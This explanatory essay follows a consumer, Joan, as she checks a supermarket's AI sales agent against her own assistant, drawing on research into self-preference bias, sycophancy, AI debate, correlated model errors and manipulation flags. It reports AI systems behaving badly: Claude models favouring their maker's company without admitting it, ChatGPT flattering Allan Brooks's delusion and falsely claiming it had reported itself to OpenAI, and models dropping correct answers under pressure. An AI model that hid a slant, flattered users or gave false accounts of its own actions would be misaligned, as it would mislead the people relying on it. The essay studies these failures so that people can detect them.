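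Accuracy tests also can't score forecasts or recommendations, where bias is easiest to hide. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) got around this by comparing each model with itself. In one test, a user considering an investment in an AI company asked how likely the "AI bubble" was to burst within five years, and only the company's name varied. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, their own maker, than when it was a competitor. GPT models showed no bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google. The Claude models' reasoning often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely acknowledged that it had affected the estimate.

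Some models may have taken the question to be about that particular company's prospects, which would justify part of the difference. But Betley and colleagues found a similar pattern when a user merely passed on a tweet that tagged the company. The biases were often small, and Betley and colleagues warn against treating the results as a ranking, because they developed most of the tests on Claude models.

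Joan can adapt this method by copying the published terms of two rival savings plans and asking the agent to compare them for someone who might need the money early. In a new conversation, she asks for the same comparison with the supermarket's plan added. If the agent lists withdrawal charges first when it compares the rivals but omits them once its own plan is included, it has changed its standards, which would be evidence of a slant even if every sentence in both answers were true.

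She can also swap the names, so that the supermarket's name stands above a rival's terms. If the ranking follows the name, the terms aren't deciding it. (An agent that has the real terms may point out the swap, which would be to its credit.)

Several things can spoil such a comparison:

- **An invented name.** *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026) found that AI search ranked the same product page lower under an invented brand than under its real one. A system may favour a familiar name without its provider having any interest in the sale, so Joan should use real names throughout or replace them all with letters.
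- **A plan that is obviously better.** In the experiments in *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), models' brand preferences were almost total when products were otherwise identical and disappeared once there was any difference in quality. The test needs plans that are close to equal.
- **A product that everyone recommends.** Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, dealt with this by comparing ten models with ties to a technology company against three without such ties. The task was to write software that needed an outside service, such as data storage. Six of the ten chose their own company's services significantly more often than the unaffiliated models did, by up to 18.8 percentage points. If an assistant recommends its provider's product in seven tries out of ten, and unaffiliated systems recommend it in six, there is little to explain.
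- **A single try.** *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) sets out a procedure for auditing brand recommendations by repeating the same query. Suppose the agent ranks a plan first in nine tries out of ten under the supermarket's name and three out of ten under a rival's. If the name made no difference, a gap that large would be only about 2 per cent likely. Six against four would mean nothing.

The wording of the request matters too. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier study in which most of 23 models, after a gentle nudge from the operator, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. When the user briefly asked for a table, such recommendations dropped sharply. Joan should therefore ask for a table when she wants advice to act on, but test the agent with an ordinary question, since asking for one might hide the steering she is looking for.

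The assistant is harder to test this way because Joan doesn't know which banks buy adverts from its provider. She could ask it to compare chatbot subscriptions, first including its provider's own and then leaving it out, but a bias there would be little evidence of bias about savings plans.

### When the system changes after the test

A score applies only to the system as it was when the user tested it. A company can change the model, the system prompt or the rules that decide which model answers, all without changing the name on the screen. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine AI providers and found that none published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model in use was the one described in its safety documents. DeepSeek, for example, kept the name "deepseek-chat" while moving it through several versions of the model.

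Such changes can be large. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same name in the developer interface. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Joan should therefore date her results, keep the questions and repeat some of them before she relies on the scores again.

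Joan has time for ten questions tonight. The assistant gets nine right and the agent eight, which is little evidence that the assistant is more accurate. She then runs the comparison of savings plans five times with the supermarket's plan and five times with only its two rivals. The agent lists the withdrawal charges every time it compares only the rivals, but just once when the supermarket's plan is included. Joan still can't see the agent's instructions, but she can now ask it about this specific pattern.

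## Having the two systems answer each other

Joan asks the agent why it lists withdrawal charges for rival plans but rarely for the supermarket's own. It replies that it was concentrating on returns, because most customers leave their money in for the full three years. She pastes the reply into her assistant and adds, "That sounds fair to me, doesn't it?" The assistant, which had called the same omission manipulative earlier that evening, agrees that the explanation is reasonable.

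The assistant may have changed its assessment because the explanation was good. But Joan also told it what she thought and gave it a paragraph of confident sales text. A chatbot receives all of this as one message from its user, so the reply depends on her wording, the model's sycophancy and the pasted text, as well as the facts. She can't tell from the reply how much each contributed. The two systems also aren't talking directly to each other, since Joan decides what each one receives from the other.

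### How easily a model gives way

In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London presented *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, a report on how well leading AI models answer questions about climate science. In one part, the researchers challenged correct answers from 15 models, first with simple disagreement, then by claiming expertise and finally with made-up evidence. Every model gave way, according to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), which carries the UN's own account. Heath's *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* (2026) reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points as a result.

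About eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first sign of disagreement, so when a model gave way, a bare objection was usually enough. This figure covers only the answers that changed. If the models had abandoned eight in ten of their correct answers, their accuracy would have fallen far more.

Models give in to some objections more readily than others. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) summarises earlier research in which asking "Are you sure?" could make a model reverse a correct answer. Models also yielded more to a claim in the first person ("I think there's no charge") than to one in the third person, whether or not the user claimed to be an expert.

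*Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) found that models were more likely to accept a user's counterargument when it came as a follow-up message than when they saw it alongside the original answer and had to judge between the two. Detailed reasoning made models more likely to give in, even when its conclusion was wrong. Casual remarks swayed them more than formal criticism did, even when the remarks gave no reason. Joan's message was a follow-up with a detailed explanation and a casual comment, so it had all three features that made models more likely to agree.

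A warm manner can also make a system less accurate. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) reports that models trained to sound warm were about 40 per cent more likely to agree with users' incorrect beliefs. Their accuracy fell most when users expressed sadness or other emotions. Models trained to sound colder were as accurate as the originals. If Joan tells a friendly assistant how anxious she is about her savings, its answer may be kinder but less accurate.

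An accusation of manipulation is partly a judgement about conduct, so research on personal quarrels is also relevant. Stanford University (2026) describes a test of 11 models that included 2,000 prompts based on Reddit posts whose writers were in the wrong, according to the consensus of other users. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* reports that the models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. In experiments with 2,405 people, participants trusted and preferred the sycophantic models, although these models distorted their judgement. Joan's sense that one of the two systems is on her side is therefore a poor reason to believe that system.

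### When another assistant disagrees

Joan could leave out her own opinion and write only that another assistant disagrees. Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, tested nearly the same thing. Five models answered 1,989 yes-or-no questions about medicine, science and law, each with a passage meant to settle the answer. The researchers then asked the models to reconsider, sometimes adding that another assistant disagreed and sometimes that an assistant specialising in the subject did. The other assistant never gave a reason.

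GPT-4o-mini gave up 10.0 per cent of its correct answers when the other assistant was anonymous and 16.9 per cent when it was a specialist. Disagreement from a specialist made all five models less accurate, by between 1.9 and 16.1 percentage points, although they still had access to the passage.

Changing an answer isn't bad in itself, since some first answers are wrong. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, h the rate at which a model abandons right answers, and b the rate at which it abandons wrong ones. Its accuracy then changes by

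(1 − a) × b − a × h

and rises only if b / h is greater than a / (1 − a). A model that starts at 90 per cent must be more than nine times as likely to drop a wrong answer as a right one, or reconsidering will make it worse. With one exception, the commercial models were only 1.1 to 2.9 times as likely.

By the same figures, a retraction is weak evidence that the original answer was wrong. If a system is right 90 per cent of the time and is 2.9 times as likely to drop a wrong answer as a right one, the chance that a dropped answer was wrong is 0.1 × 2.9 / (0.1 × 2.9 + 0.9), or about 24 per cent, so roughly three in four dropped answers were right.

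Claude Opus 4.8, one of four newer models that Tang and Lin tested on a smaller set of 250 questions, was the only model whose accuracy did not fall, so this weakness may not be permanent. But a rival's reply usually includes reasons, and these seem to make the problem worse. In a test on five models, adding a short argument to the specialist's disagreement raised the rate of changed answers by 12.7 to 35.6 percentage points. Some of that increase may come from other differences between the prompts, including the amount of filler text.

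Joan's two systems may not be equally easy to persuade. Her assistant probably has no instructions about this savings plan and may back down quickly. The supermarket can instruct its agent to defend the plan whatever a customer says. If Joan carries messages back and forth until one side concedes, the system that is harder to persuade will win, whether or not it is right.

### Whether hearing both sides helps

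Even if the systems' concessions mean little, Joan might learn something from reading their arguments. AI safety researchers have studied this as "debate", which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge who knows less than they do decides which is right. Researchers hope that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. They usually compare debate with a single adviser who argues for one answer, which may be wrong.

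Early results depended on what the debaters knew that the judge did not. As Carro and colleagues recount, Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that short debates did not help judges answer questions about a text. Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters had read a source text hidden from the judge, and Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges in the same situation. In the last two studies, the debaters could quote from the hidden text and the judge could tell which quotations were genuine. A second debater helps there because it has also read the text and can point out what a quotation leaves out.

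Carro and colleagues' human judges had no text to check. In one of the five experiments, people chose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technical development, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They then read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement, in three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again. The share of correct answers rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Among people who instead questioned a single adviser, it fell from 51.25 to 48.75 per cent, a change that could easily be due to chance.

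The gain from debate is less impressive than it looks, because the debate group started below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. If everyone had guessed the second time, the group would still have improved by about nine points. The group's final score was also not far above 50 per cent. In another experiment, people who read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic were right 58.4 per cent of the time, with a margin of error from 49 to 67 per cent.

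So more than four people in ten were still wrong after hearing both sides. In a larger pool of judges who had read debates, 61.3 per cent were right overall, compared with 74 per cent of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. Combining several people's answers by majority vote raised accuracy from 43.1 to 62.5 per cent, but group discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy. Joan might do better to send both arguments to a few friends and ask each one separately than to discuss them in a group chat.

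Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose a subject on which people already had strong views. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half sceptical, to judge factual claims such as whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. The AI debaters, both GPT-4o, had reference sources to cite, and the judges could put questions to them. This is how often the judges were right before and after:

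| Judges | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical beliefs | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate made both people with mainstream beliefs and sceptics about seven points more accurate. The single adviser made people with mainstream beliefs less accurate and sceptics somewhat more accurate, so debate was clearly better only for people with mainstream beliefs. For sceptics, the difference between the two methods could be due to chance.

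The single adviser did the most damage when it argued for a wrong answer to someone who had started with the right one. Only 49.3 per cent of those judgements were still correct at the end. A second adviser seems to protect against this, at least for people with mainstream beliefs, who went from right to wrong in 8.6 per cent of debates, compared with 22.9 per cent of sessions with a single adviser.

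But the researchers had made the single adviser argue for the wrong answer about half the time. If Joan's assistant is right about savings plans nine times in ten, she would be right more often by following it than by judging a debate as accurately as Rahman and colleagues' participants did. Hearing both sides helps most when she doesn't know how good or honest her adviser is, which is roughly her position tonight.

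### From debates to accusations

In all these experiments, the researchers gave one side the true answer to defend, so the judges always heard somebody argue for it. Both of Joan's systems may be wrong, so she may never hear the true answer. The debaters also had equal space and similar information, and had to defend their side to the end. Joan's agent may have documents that her assistant hasn't seen, and her assistant may drop a correct answer because she sounded doubtful.

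The subject matter also differs. People who read a debate about masks will learn something about masks, but two systems can accuse each other of bias at length without adding any facts about the savings plan. A debate that helps people with a factual question may not help them decide which system is honest.

Joan can read the plan's terms, whereas the judges in Carro and colleagues' experiments had little to go on beyond the arguments. An exchange about what the terms contain might therefore help her more than the debates helped them. But the experiments give little reason to expect any benefit from an exchange about who is manipulating whom.

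She also has to be wary of the features that make an argument sound good. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) gave more than 200 people AI recommendations with written explanations. Some recommendations were wrong and came with explanations designed to persuade. People trusted these explanations nearly as much as ordinary explanations of correct answers. The most misleading ones resembled expert advice. They cited sources or statistics, kept a neutral tone and reasoned in a way that suited the subject.

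People were more vulnerable on harder tasks, and more vulnerable in factual fields such as medicine and business than in mathematics and law. Their trust depended mostly on the explanation in front of them, and little of it carried over from one task to the next. These results concern trust in one system's explanation, and an objection from a second system might have made people more careful. Still, the results count against the natural rule of siding with whichever system stays calm and gives figures. If Joan's assistant sounds alarmed and the agent replies politely with a percentage, the agent may seem more trustworthy without having addressed the accusation.

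### A fairer exchange

Joan can avoid many of these problems by changing how she carries messages between the two systems:

1. **Ask one question that a document can settle.** "What would it cost to close this plan after a year?" has an answer in the terms. "Are you manipulating me?" doesn't.
2. **Use the same neutral words for both, as with the test questions.** This time she also pastes the plan's terms into each chat.
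3. **Get both answers before showing either system the other's.** Otherwise the second can build its answer around attacking the first. Carro and colleagues had their debaters write at the same time because in earlier research, judges tended to favour the second speaker.
4. **Show each system the two answers together.** She calls them A and B and asks which one the terms support. This makes the task more like the side-by-side comparison in Kim and Khashabi's experiments, in which models were less likely to give in. Leaving out the names also avoids the "own selection" effect described earlier and any deference to a supposed specialist.
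5. **Swap A and B and ask again.** If a system chooses A both times, it is following the order and its choice means nothing.
6. **Open every quotation in the original document.** She accepts a change of answer only if she can find the words that justify it.

Joan has to do the last step herself. Tang and Lin tried a prompt intended to make models rely on the evidence before changing an answer. The prompt cut the number of correct answers that models abandoned from 171 to 76 when the disagreement came without an argument, but it helped less when an argument was included.

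Each step has some support, but the evidence comes from separate experiments, so how well the steps work together is a guess. The procedure also takes six messages for one question, so Joan should save it for a disagreement that could change her decision.

She has one. The agent now says that customers can take money out of the plan without a charge. Joan first writes to her assistant, "The agent says you're wrong and I can take money out for free. Are you sure?" The assistant apologises and says that withdrawals are free after all. She knows this can't be quite right, because she has read clause 4.

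Joan starts again, this time following the steps. In a new conversation with each system, she pastes the terms and asks, "Under these terms, can a customer take out any money during the three years without paying a charge? Quote the words that decide it." The assistant answers no and quotes clause 4. The agent answers yes, up to 10 per cent of the balance each year, and quotes clause 9. She missed that clause earlier because she had searched for "withdraw", and the clause says "partial access".

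She then shows both answers to each system, in both orders. The assistant and the agent both choose "yes" each time, but only the assistant points out that clause 9 doesn't apply until after the first anniversary. Joan opens clause 9 and finds both the allowance and the condition. From the second year, she could take out about £800 a year without charge. If she needed more than that, or any money in the first year, she would have to pay the charge in clause 4.

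Her assistant changed its answer in both attempts, but only in the second could she find the sentence that justified the change.

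## Asking another AI system or starting a new conversation

Joan got more useful answers from two new conversations than from arguing in the old ones. She could also ask a third assistant that has not seen the quarrel. In the best-documented case of one assistant undoing another's influence this way, ChatGPT praised Allan Brooks's mathematical theory and Gemini rejected it.

### Allan Brooks, ChatGPT and Gemini

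In May 2025 Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter from near Toronto, asked ChatGPT to explain pi after watching a video about it with his eight-year-old son. The conversations that followed took about 300 hours over 21 days, according to DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*, which republishes a New York Times investigation of his 3,000-page transcript. ChatGPT told him that his vague ideas about numbers that change over time were revolutionary. It later claimed these ideas had broken the encryption that protects payments and urged him to warn security agencies, which he did.

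Brooks had never finished high school, and he kept doubting what he had found. He asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and it reassured him every time. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) recounts that he also looked for other opinions. Four friends who saw screenshots were enthusiastic. His older brother told him to snap out of it, but ChatGPT told him that not everyone was ready for his findings.

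Brooks tried Gemini twice. The first time, around 17 May, it replied that if the theory were viable, he would have a mind "operating on a level almost unprecedented in human history". The reply left open whether the theory was viable, but ChatGPT wholeheartedly agreed with the praise.

On 24 May he opened a new chat with Gemini and asked how likely it was that such a framework would be incorrect if someone, hypothetically, had built it with ChatGPT. Gemini put the chance that the discovery was real at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". It added that ChatGPT was probably mirroring its user's excitement and had not run the tests it reported.

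Brooks pressed Gemini on particular claims, such as the supposed benchmark results, and took its objections back to ChatGPT, which defended the work. For about half an hour he pasted each system's replies into the other, and Gemini answered every defence. ChatGPT then admitted that the discoveries were false and apologised. Neither account reports that ChatGPT accused Gemini of bias, so only Gemini made accusations.

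ChatGPT's confession was weak evidence, for the same reason other retractions are. Soon afterwards it told Brooks that it had reported itself to a human team at OpenAI, which it could not do. Gemini's reasons were better evidence, as was the lack of replies from the many experts Brooks had written to. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom the Times later consulted, found nothing persuasive in the formulas or the programs.

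### What a system without the history can see

A chatbot composes each reply from the whole conversation so far. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who read parts of the transcript, compares chatbots to improvising actors who keep adding to a scene. By late May, the ChatGPT conversation was about a world-changing discovery. Gemini, which had not helped build that story, received all of it in one message.

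The Times tested this by giving Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash short stretches of the conversation, fewer than 20 messages each, and asking them for the next reply. Both behaved much as ChatGPT had, wherever they joined the conversation. When Brooks wrote that he was obsessed and hadn't eaten that day, they confirmed his breakthroughs and encouraged him to eat. This was one conversation, and the Gemini version may not have been the one Brooks used, but the test suggests that the conversation history influenced the replies more than which company made the model.

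If so, a new conversation with ChatGPT might have worked as well. Neither account reports that anyone tried it, and there are reasons to doubt it. ChatGPT's memory feature may carry details from earlier chats into the new one unless the user switches it off. Gemini's first answer also made matters worse, even though it came from outside the ChatGPT conversation. Brooks later realised that his first questions had been leading.

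His second attempt wasn't entirely neutral either, because asking for the odds that a discovery is *incorrect* suggests doubt. A model that agrees with an enthusiastic user may also agree with a doubtful one. Gemini was right, but its specific objections gave Brooks better grounds for believing it than its "0%" did.

Starting a new conversation also doesn't fix a model's other faults. The model still has the same gaps in its knowledge, and a new chat with the supermarket's agent still begins with the supermarket's instructions. A different company's assistant at least has different instructions and serves a different commercial interest.

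The Brooks case also has a selection problem. If Gemini's second answer had been like its first, he might have gone on believing, and nobody would have reported that Gemini ended his delusion. DT Next mentions only the successful attempt. His case shows that a second assistant can break a delusion, but we can't infer from it how often a second assistant reinforces one.

### What agreement is worth

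If two assistants are each right 80 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, both are right 64 per cent of the time and both are wrong 4 per cent, so they are right about 94 per cent of the time when they agree. If the second assistant instead repeats the first one's answer half the time, both are right 72 per cent of the time and both are wrong 12 per cent, so they are right in 0.72 / 0.84, or about 86 per cent, of the cases where they agree.

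Systems needn't copy each other for this to happen. They only have to make mistakes on the same questions. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for two models judging false claims, and the same algebra works here. If p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors, then

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)].

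For two systems that are each right 80 per cent of the time, the formula gives:

| Correlation between errors | How often they agree | How often they are right when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 68% | 94% |
| 0.4 | 81% | 87% |
| 0.5 (the same as repeating half the time) | 84% | 86% |
| 1 (always wrong together) | 100% | 80% |

Measured correlations are close to those in the middle rows. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 models from nine companies, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.46 on a mixture of fairly easy tests and 0.38 on a harder one. All 15 were wrong together on about 3 per cent of the questions in each set.

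More systems add less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models judge how pairs of sentences were related, such as whether one followed from the other, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that k models are worth is roughly

k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation),

which for nine models with an average correlation of 0.39 comes to about 2.2. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of that quality would have been right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Some of these questions were ambiguous even to people, but shared difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall. By the same reasoning, Brooks's 50 reassurances from one conversation were worth little more than one.

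Models that get a question wrong tend to give the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, lower than the best single model, which scored 90.5. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, so better models won't necessarily be better at checking each other.

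Choosing a different company's model helps only a little. In Chen's harder test, the correlation was 0.40 between models from the same company and 0.38 between models from different ones. Gorbett and colleagues found a larger drop, from 0.36 to 0.26, when they read the judgements from the internal states of 15 downloadable models instead of their written answers. But pairs from different families still accepted the same false claim nearly as often as pairs from the same family (8.9 against 9.8 per cent), and another way of reading the models reversed the order. A second system's accuracy seems to matter at least as much as who made it.

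Disagreement is more useful. If two systems that are each right 80 per cent of the time give opposite answers, each has only an even chance of being right, however correlated their errors are. Joan can't tell from this which one is wrong, but she knows that one of them is and that she should look at a document before acting.

### Common training text, common searches and planted pages

Models can share errors because they learned from much of the same text. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models consistently gave some of the same wrong answers to difficult science questions. It suggests biases from training, common misconceptions and faulty questions as possible causes.

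Web search can also lead two assistants to the same false answer, because they may find the same pages, or different pages that repeat one story. Some people publish such pages on purpose. NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, asked chatbots in Mandarin how many Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president. DeepSeek cited the Russian state outlet Sputnik for the false claim that more than a third of the population had signed. Microsoft's Copilot supported the same story with an article from AmigoNews, one of 13 fake news sites that the Chinese government reportedly controls. A user comparing the two answers would have seen the same false story backed by different sources.

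An AI company's home country may matter too. Mediaweek's *Study* (2026) reports that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk false claims favourable to China 53 per cent of the time. Checking one of these chatbots against another would be a poor test of such claims.

Good sources spread between systems in the same way. In August 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact published a trial in which it put neutrally worded questions to Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models just before its fact checks came out, and again afterwards. It found 39 major errors in the first five months, many of them shared by several models. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all accepted a fake picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane as real. Grok and ChatGPT said a fire in Glasgow was in Tel Aviv, and ChatGPT supplied a street name and the date of the supposed original footage.

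After Full Fact published its articles, every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture gave the correct answer, and the same happened with a miscaptioned Green Party video. The models often cited the same article, so their agreement reflected one fact-checker's work rather than several separate findings.

Some errors remained. Gemini 3.1 Pro still labeled real footage of a market fire as AI-generated. Grok withdrew a false quotation attributed to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but then denied that he was the mayor. Google objected that Full Fact had used outdated models through a developer channel, and OpenAI said the test didn't reproduce the ordinary ChatGPT experience. These are fair objections to the error rate, but they don't explain why different companies' models made the same mistakes.

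### How well assistants check contested claims

On some contested subjects, assistants now do fairly well. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment with NewsGuard on 15 false stories spread by Russia, China, Iran or their allies. For each story, the researchers asked six popular chatbots one neutral question and one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time.

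The chatbots also left falsehoods unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did, and the AI summaries above search results did so most often. Google replied that the questions were unusual and that many of the "failed" answers still gave useful context and links. Some of the chatbots' mixed answers included a warning, but in one Meta AI answer it came in the sixth paragraph, after the answer had begun by treating a false story as a real magazine report.

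In everyday use, people on X (formerly Twitter) publicly ask Grok and Perplexity whether posts are true. In June 2025, DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) analysed about 130,000 posts and found that Grok gave inaccurate and conflicting answers. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, studied about 1.67 million requests to the two bots from February to September 2025. When both bots rated the same post, they agreed 52.6 per cent of the time, and in 13.6 per cent of cases one called it true and the other false.

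Human fact-checkers often disagreed with Grok and Perplexity, but they also often disagreed with one another. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5 per cent of the time and Perplexity 57.7 per cent, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0 per cent of the time. In a later version of the study with 188 posts, Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 57.9 per cent of the time, and they agreed with one another 59.3 per cent of the time.

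Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, report much higher agreement between the bots. They gave Perplexity's model 600 queried posts from early 2026 without revealing Grok's verdicts. It agreed with Grok on 84.2 per cent of the posts Grok had called true and 79.8 per cent of those Grok had called false. Much of the difference probably comes from the counting, because these percentages leave out posts on which Grok's verdict was mixed or Perplexity reached no clear one. Wack and Warren also warn that where both models make the same mistake, their agreement overstates their accuracy.

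Users on X who ask Grok for a second opinion often get little they can check. In Wack and Warren's larger sample, only 30.4 per cent of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link, and most of the others referred vaguely to reports or searches.

People's choice of bot is also linked to their politics. Renault and colleagues found that people who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the reverse was true of Perplexity. In their survey experiment, seeing an AI fact check made people's beliefs more accurate, but Republicans and Democrats responded differently to Grok's fact checks when they knew the source. Someone who picks the assistant their own side prefers may also be choosing which answer they get.

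### Whom a model trusts

Joan might be tempted to tell the third assistant what everyone else thinks. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) tested how four models respond to that. They asked the models yes-or-no questions and added that a number of friends, experts or other AI models had all given a certain answer. They had made up these answers, and only half were correct.

On reading questions, the models were wrong about 11 per cent of the time when they heard nobody's opinion. They gave a particular wrong answer 16 per cent of the time when nine other AI models supposedly agreed on it, and 36.5 per cent of the time when nine experts did. On moral questions, they gave the wrong answer 64 per cent of the time when experts supposedly backed it and 39 per cent when AI models did, though they often disagreed with the official answers to those questions anyway.

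In a second experiment, models were given opposite answers by one person and one other AI model. The models seldom changed their own answers, but when they did, they moved towards a human expert's answer 81 to 95 per cent of the time, depending on the task. If the person was a friend, they moved towards the friend's answer 28 to 40 per cent of the time and otherwise towards the other AI's.

Deferring to experts is sensible when the experts are real, but these models had only a word in the question to go on, and anybody can type that word. If the agent writes that "our savings experts recommend this plan" and Joan pastes it in, the third assistant may give the supermarket's opinion too much weight. If she writes that her brother doubts the plan, the assistant may give too little weight to his opinion.

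### Asking without suggesting the answer

As with the test questions, Joan should leave out the dispute and her own view. The request should also ask for something that could come out either way:

| A question that suggests its answer | A more neutral question |
|---|---|
| Is this sales agent manipulating me? | Here are a sales conversation and the product's terms. What do the terms contradict, and what costs does the seller leave out? If there is nothing, say so. |
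| My assistant says this plan is a bad deal. Do you agree? | How much interest would each of these two accounts pay if the saver closed it after one, two or three years? |
| An expert told me this charge is normal. Is that right? | What do three-year savings plans usually charge for early withdrawals? Link to the terms of some examples. |
| I've found a way to break modern encryption. How important is it? | Someone claims to have broken modern encryption. What are the likely explanations, and what test would tell them apart? |

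To ask the first neutral question, Joan has to paste in the old conversation. That seems risky after what happened when Claude and Gemini read Brooks's, but the Times had asked those models to *continue* his conversation. It would probably be safer for Joan to present hers as a document about two other parties and ask for an assessment, although nobody seems to have compared the two approaches directly.

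Joan can also ask about a claim and its opposite in separate new chats. Gorbett and colleagues use this method to catch errors without knowing the right answer. If a model labels both "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72" as true, one of those labels must be wrong. Joan could ask in one chat whether the plan beats an easy-access account for someone who closes it after a year, and in another whether the easy-access account beats the plan. Two yeses would mean that the system's answer depends on how she words the question. One yes and one no would be consistent, but both could still be wrong.

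Supplying good evidence also helps. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 political claims. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert interviewed by NPR, recommends asking a chatbot to look at the evidence and sources again and summarise them. He finds that the second answer is usually better, though this is his own experience, not the result of a trial. Unlike "Are you sure?", his request gives the model something to examine and doesn't hint that the first answer was wrong.

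Joan chooses an assistant from a third company, switches its memory off and pastes in the plan's terms without the supermarket's name. She asks the second neutral question, which compares the plan with the account that pays 3.5 per cent. The assistant works out that someone who closes the plan after one year would earn £203 after the charge, compared with £280 from the other account. She does the sum herself and gets the same figures, so she doesn't need to know how independent the assistant is.

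Then she asks whether a charge of 180 days' interest is usual. The third assistant answers yes and links to a money blog. Her own assistant, in a new chat, also answers yes and links to a comparison site. She opens both pages and finds the same paragraph on each, copied from the supermarket's press release.

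## Warnings, labels and monitoring tools that help or fail

Joan has had to ask for every second opinion so far. A monitoring tool would give her one without being asked, by warning her when the supermarket's agent seems manipulative. A law could require the supermarket to label its agent or state the agent's purpose. In 2026 several groups of researchers tested aids like these on people in live conversations with AI systems. Such an aid can help someone notice manipulation, protect her beliefs or change what she does, and it may do one of these without the others.

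### Flags inside the conversation

Smith and colleagues built DISARM, an interface that marks manipulative replies as they arrive. Their 488 American participants first rated, from 0 to 100, how true eight statements were. Each then chose a topic they were fairly unsure about and discussed it with a Gemini model for seven to ten messages. The researchers had instructed the model to steer people towards a harmful aim without revealing it, for example by nudging someone who asked about money towards high-risk decisions.

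After the model's third reply, 238 participants saw a notice warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a tag under each manipulative reply showed the kind of pressure it used (emotional, cognitive or social). Clicking on the reply highlighted the manipulative phrase and showed the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve. The other 250 participants had an ordinary chat window.

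People's beliefs moved an average of 15.3 points towards the model's aim without the flags and 3.3 points with them. People varied a great deal in both groups, but the difference of about 12 points is clear, with a plausible range of about 8 to 16. The flags also lowered people's trust in the model's good intentions from 5.0 to 3.5 out of 7, but had a smaller effect on whether they planned to follow its advice. Confidence rose by about 11 points in both groups, so the flags don't seem to have worked by making people generally unsure.

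The difficulty is that the flags came from the model itself. Before writing each reply, it had to choose a tactic and a hidden aim from a list, and DISARM displayed its choice. A monitor from another company would have only the text of each reply.

Smith and colleagues also tried working from the text. Two of them labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately, with a kappa between 0.35 and 0.49, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. An AI classifier's agreement with them was barely better than chance, at 0.01 to 0.11. The 12-point benefit therefore shows what well-informed flags can do, and a tool that Joan could install today might do much less. The experiment also had no honest agent, so it can't show how the flags would affect good advice.

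Participants who saw the flags carried on with the conversation in 40.5 per cent of their 1,927 messages. They disputed what the model had said in 28.4 per cent and its motives in 4.6 per cent. People who more often went along with the model tended to move further towards its aim, and those who disputed the content moved slightly less. Confronting its motives had no clear link with the direction of change. People who are hard to persuade may argue more, so these results don't prove that arguing protects anyone. Still, disputing content seems sensible, since claims are easier to check than motives.

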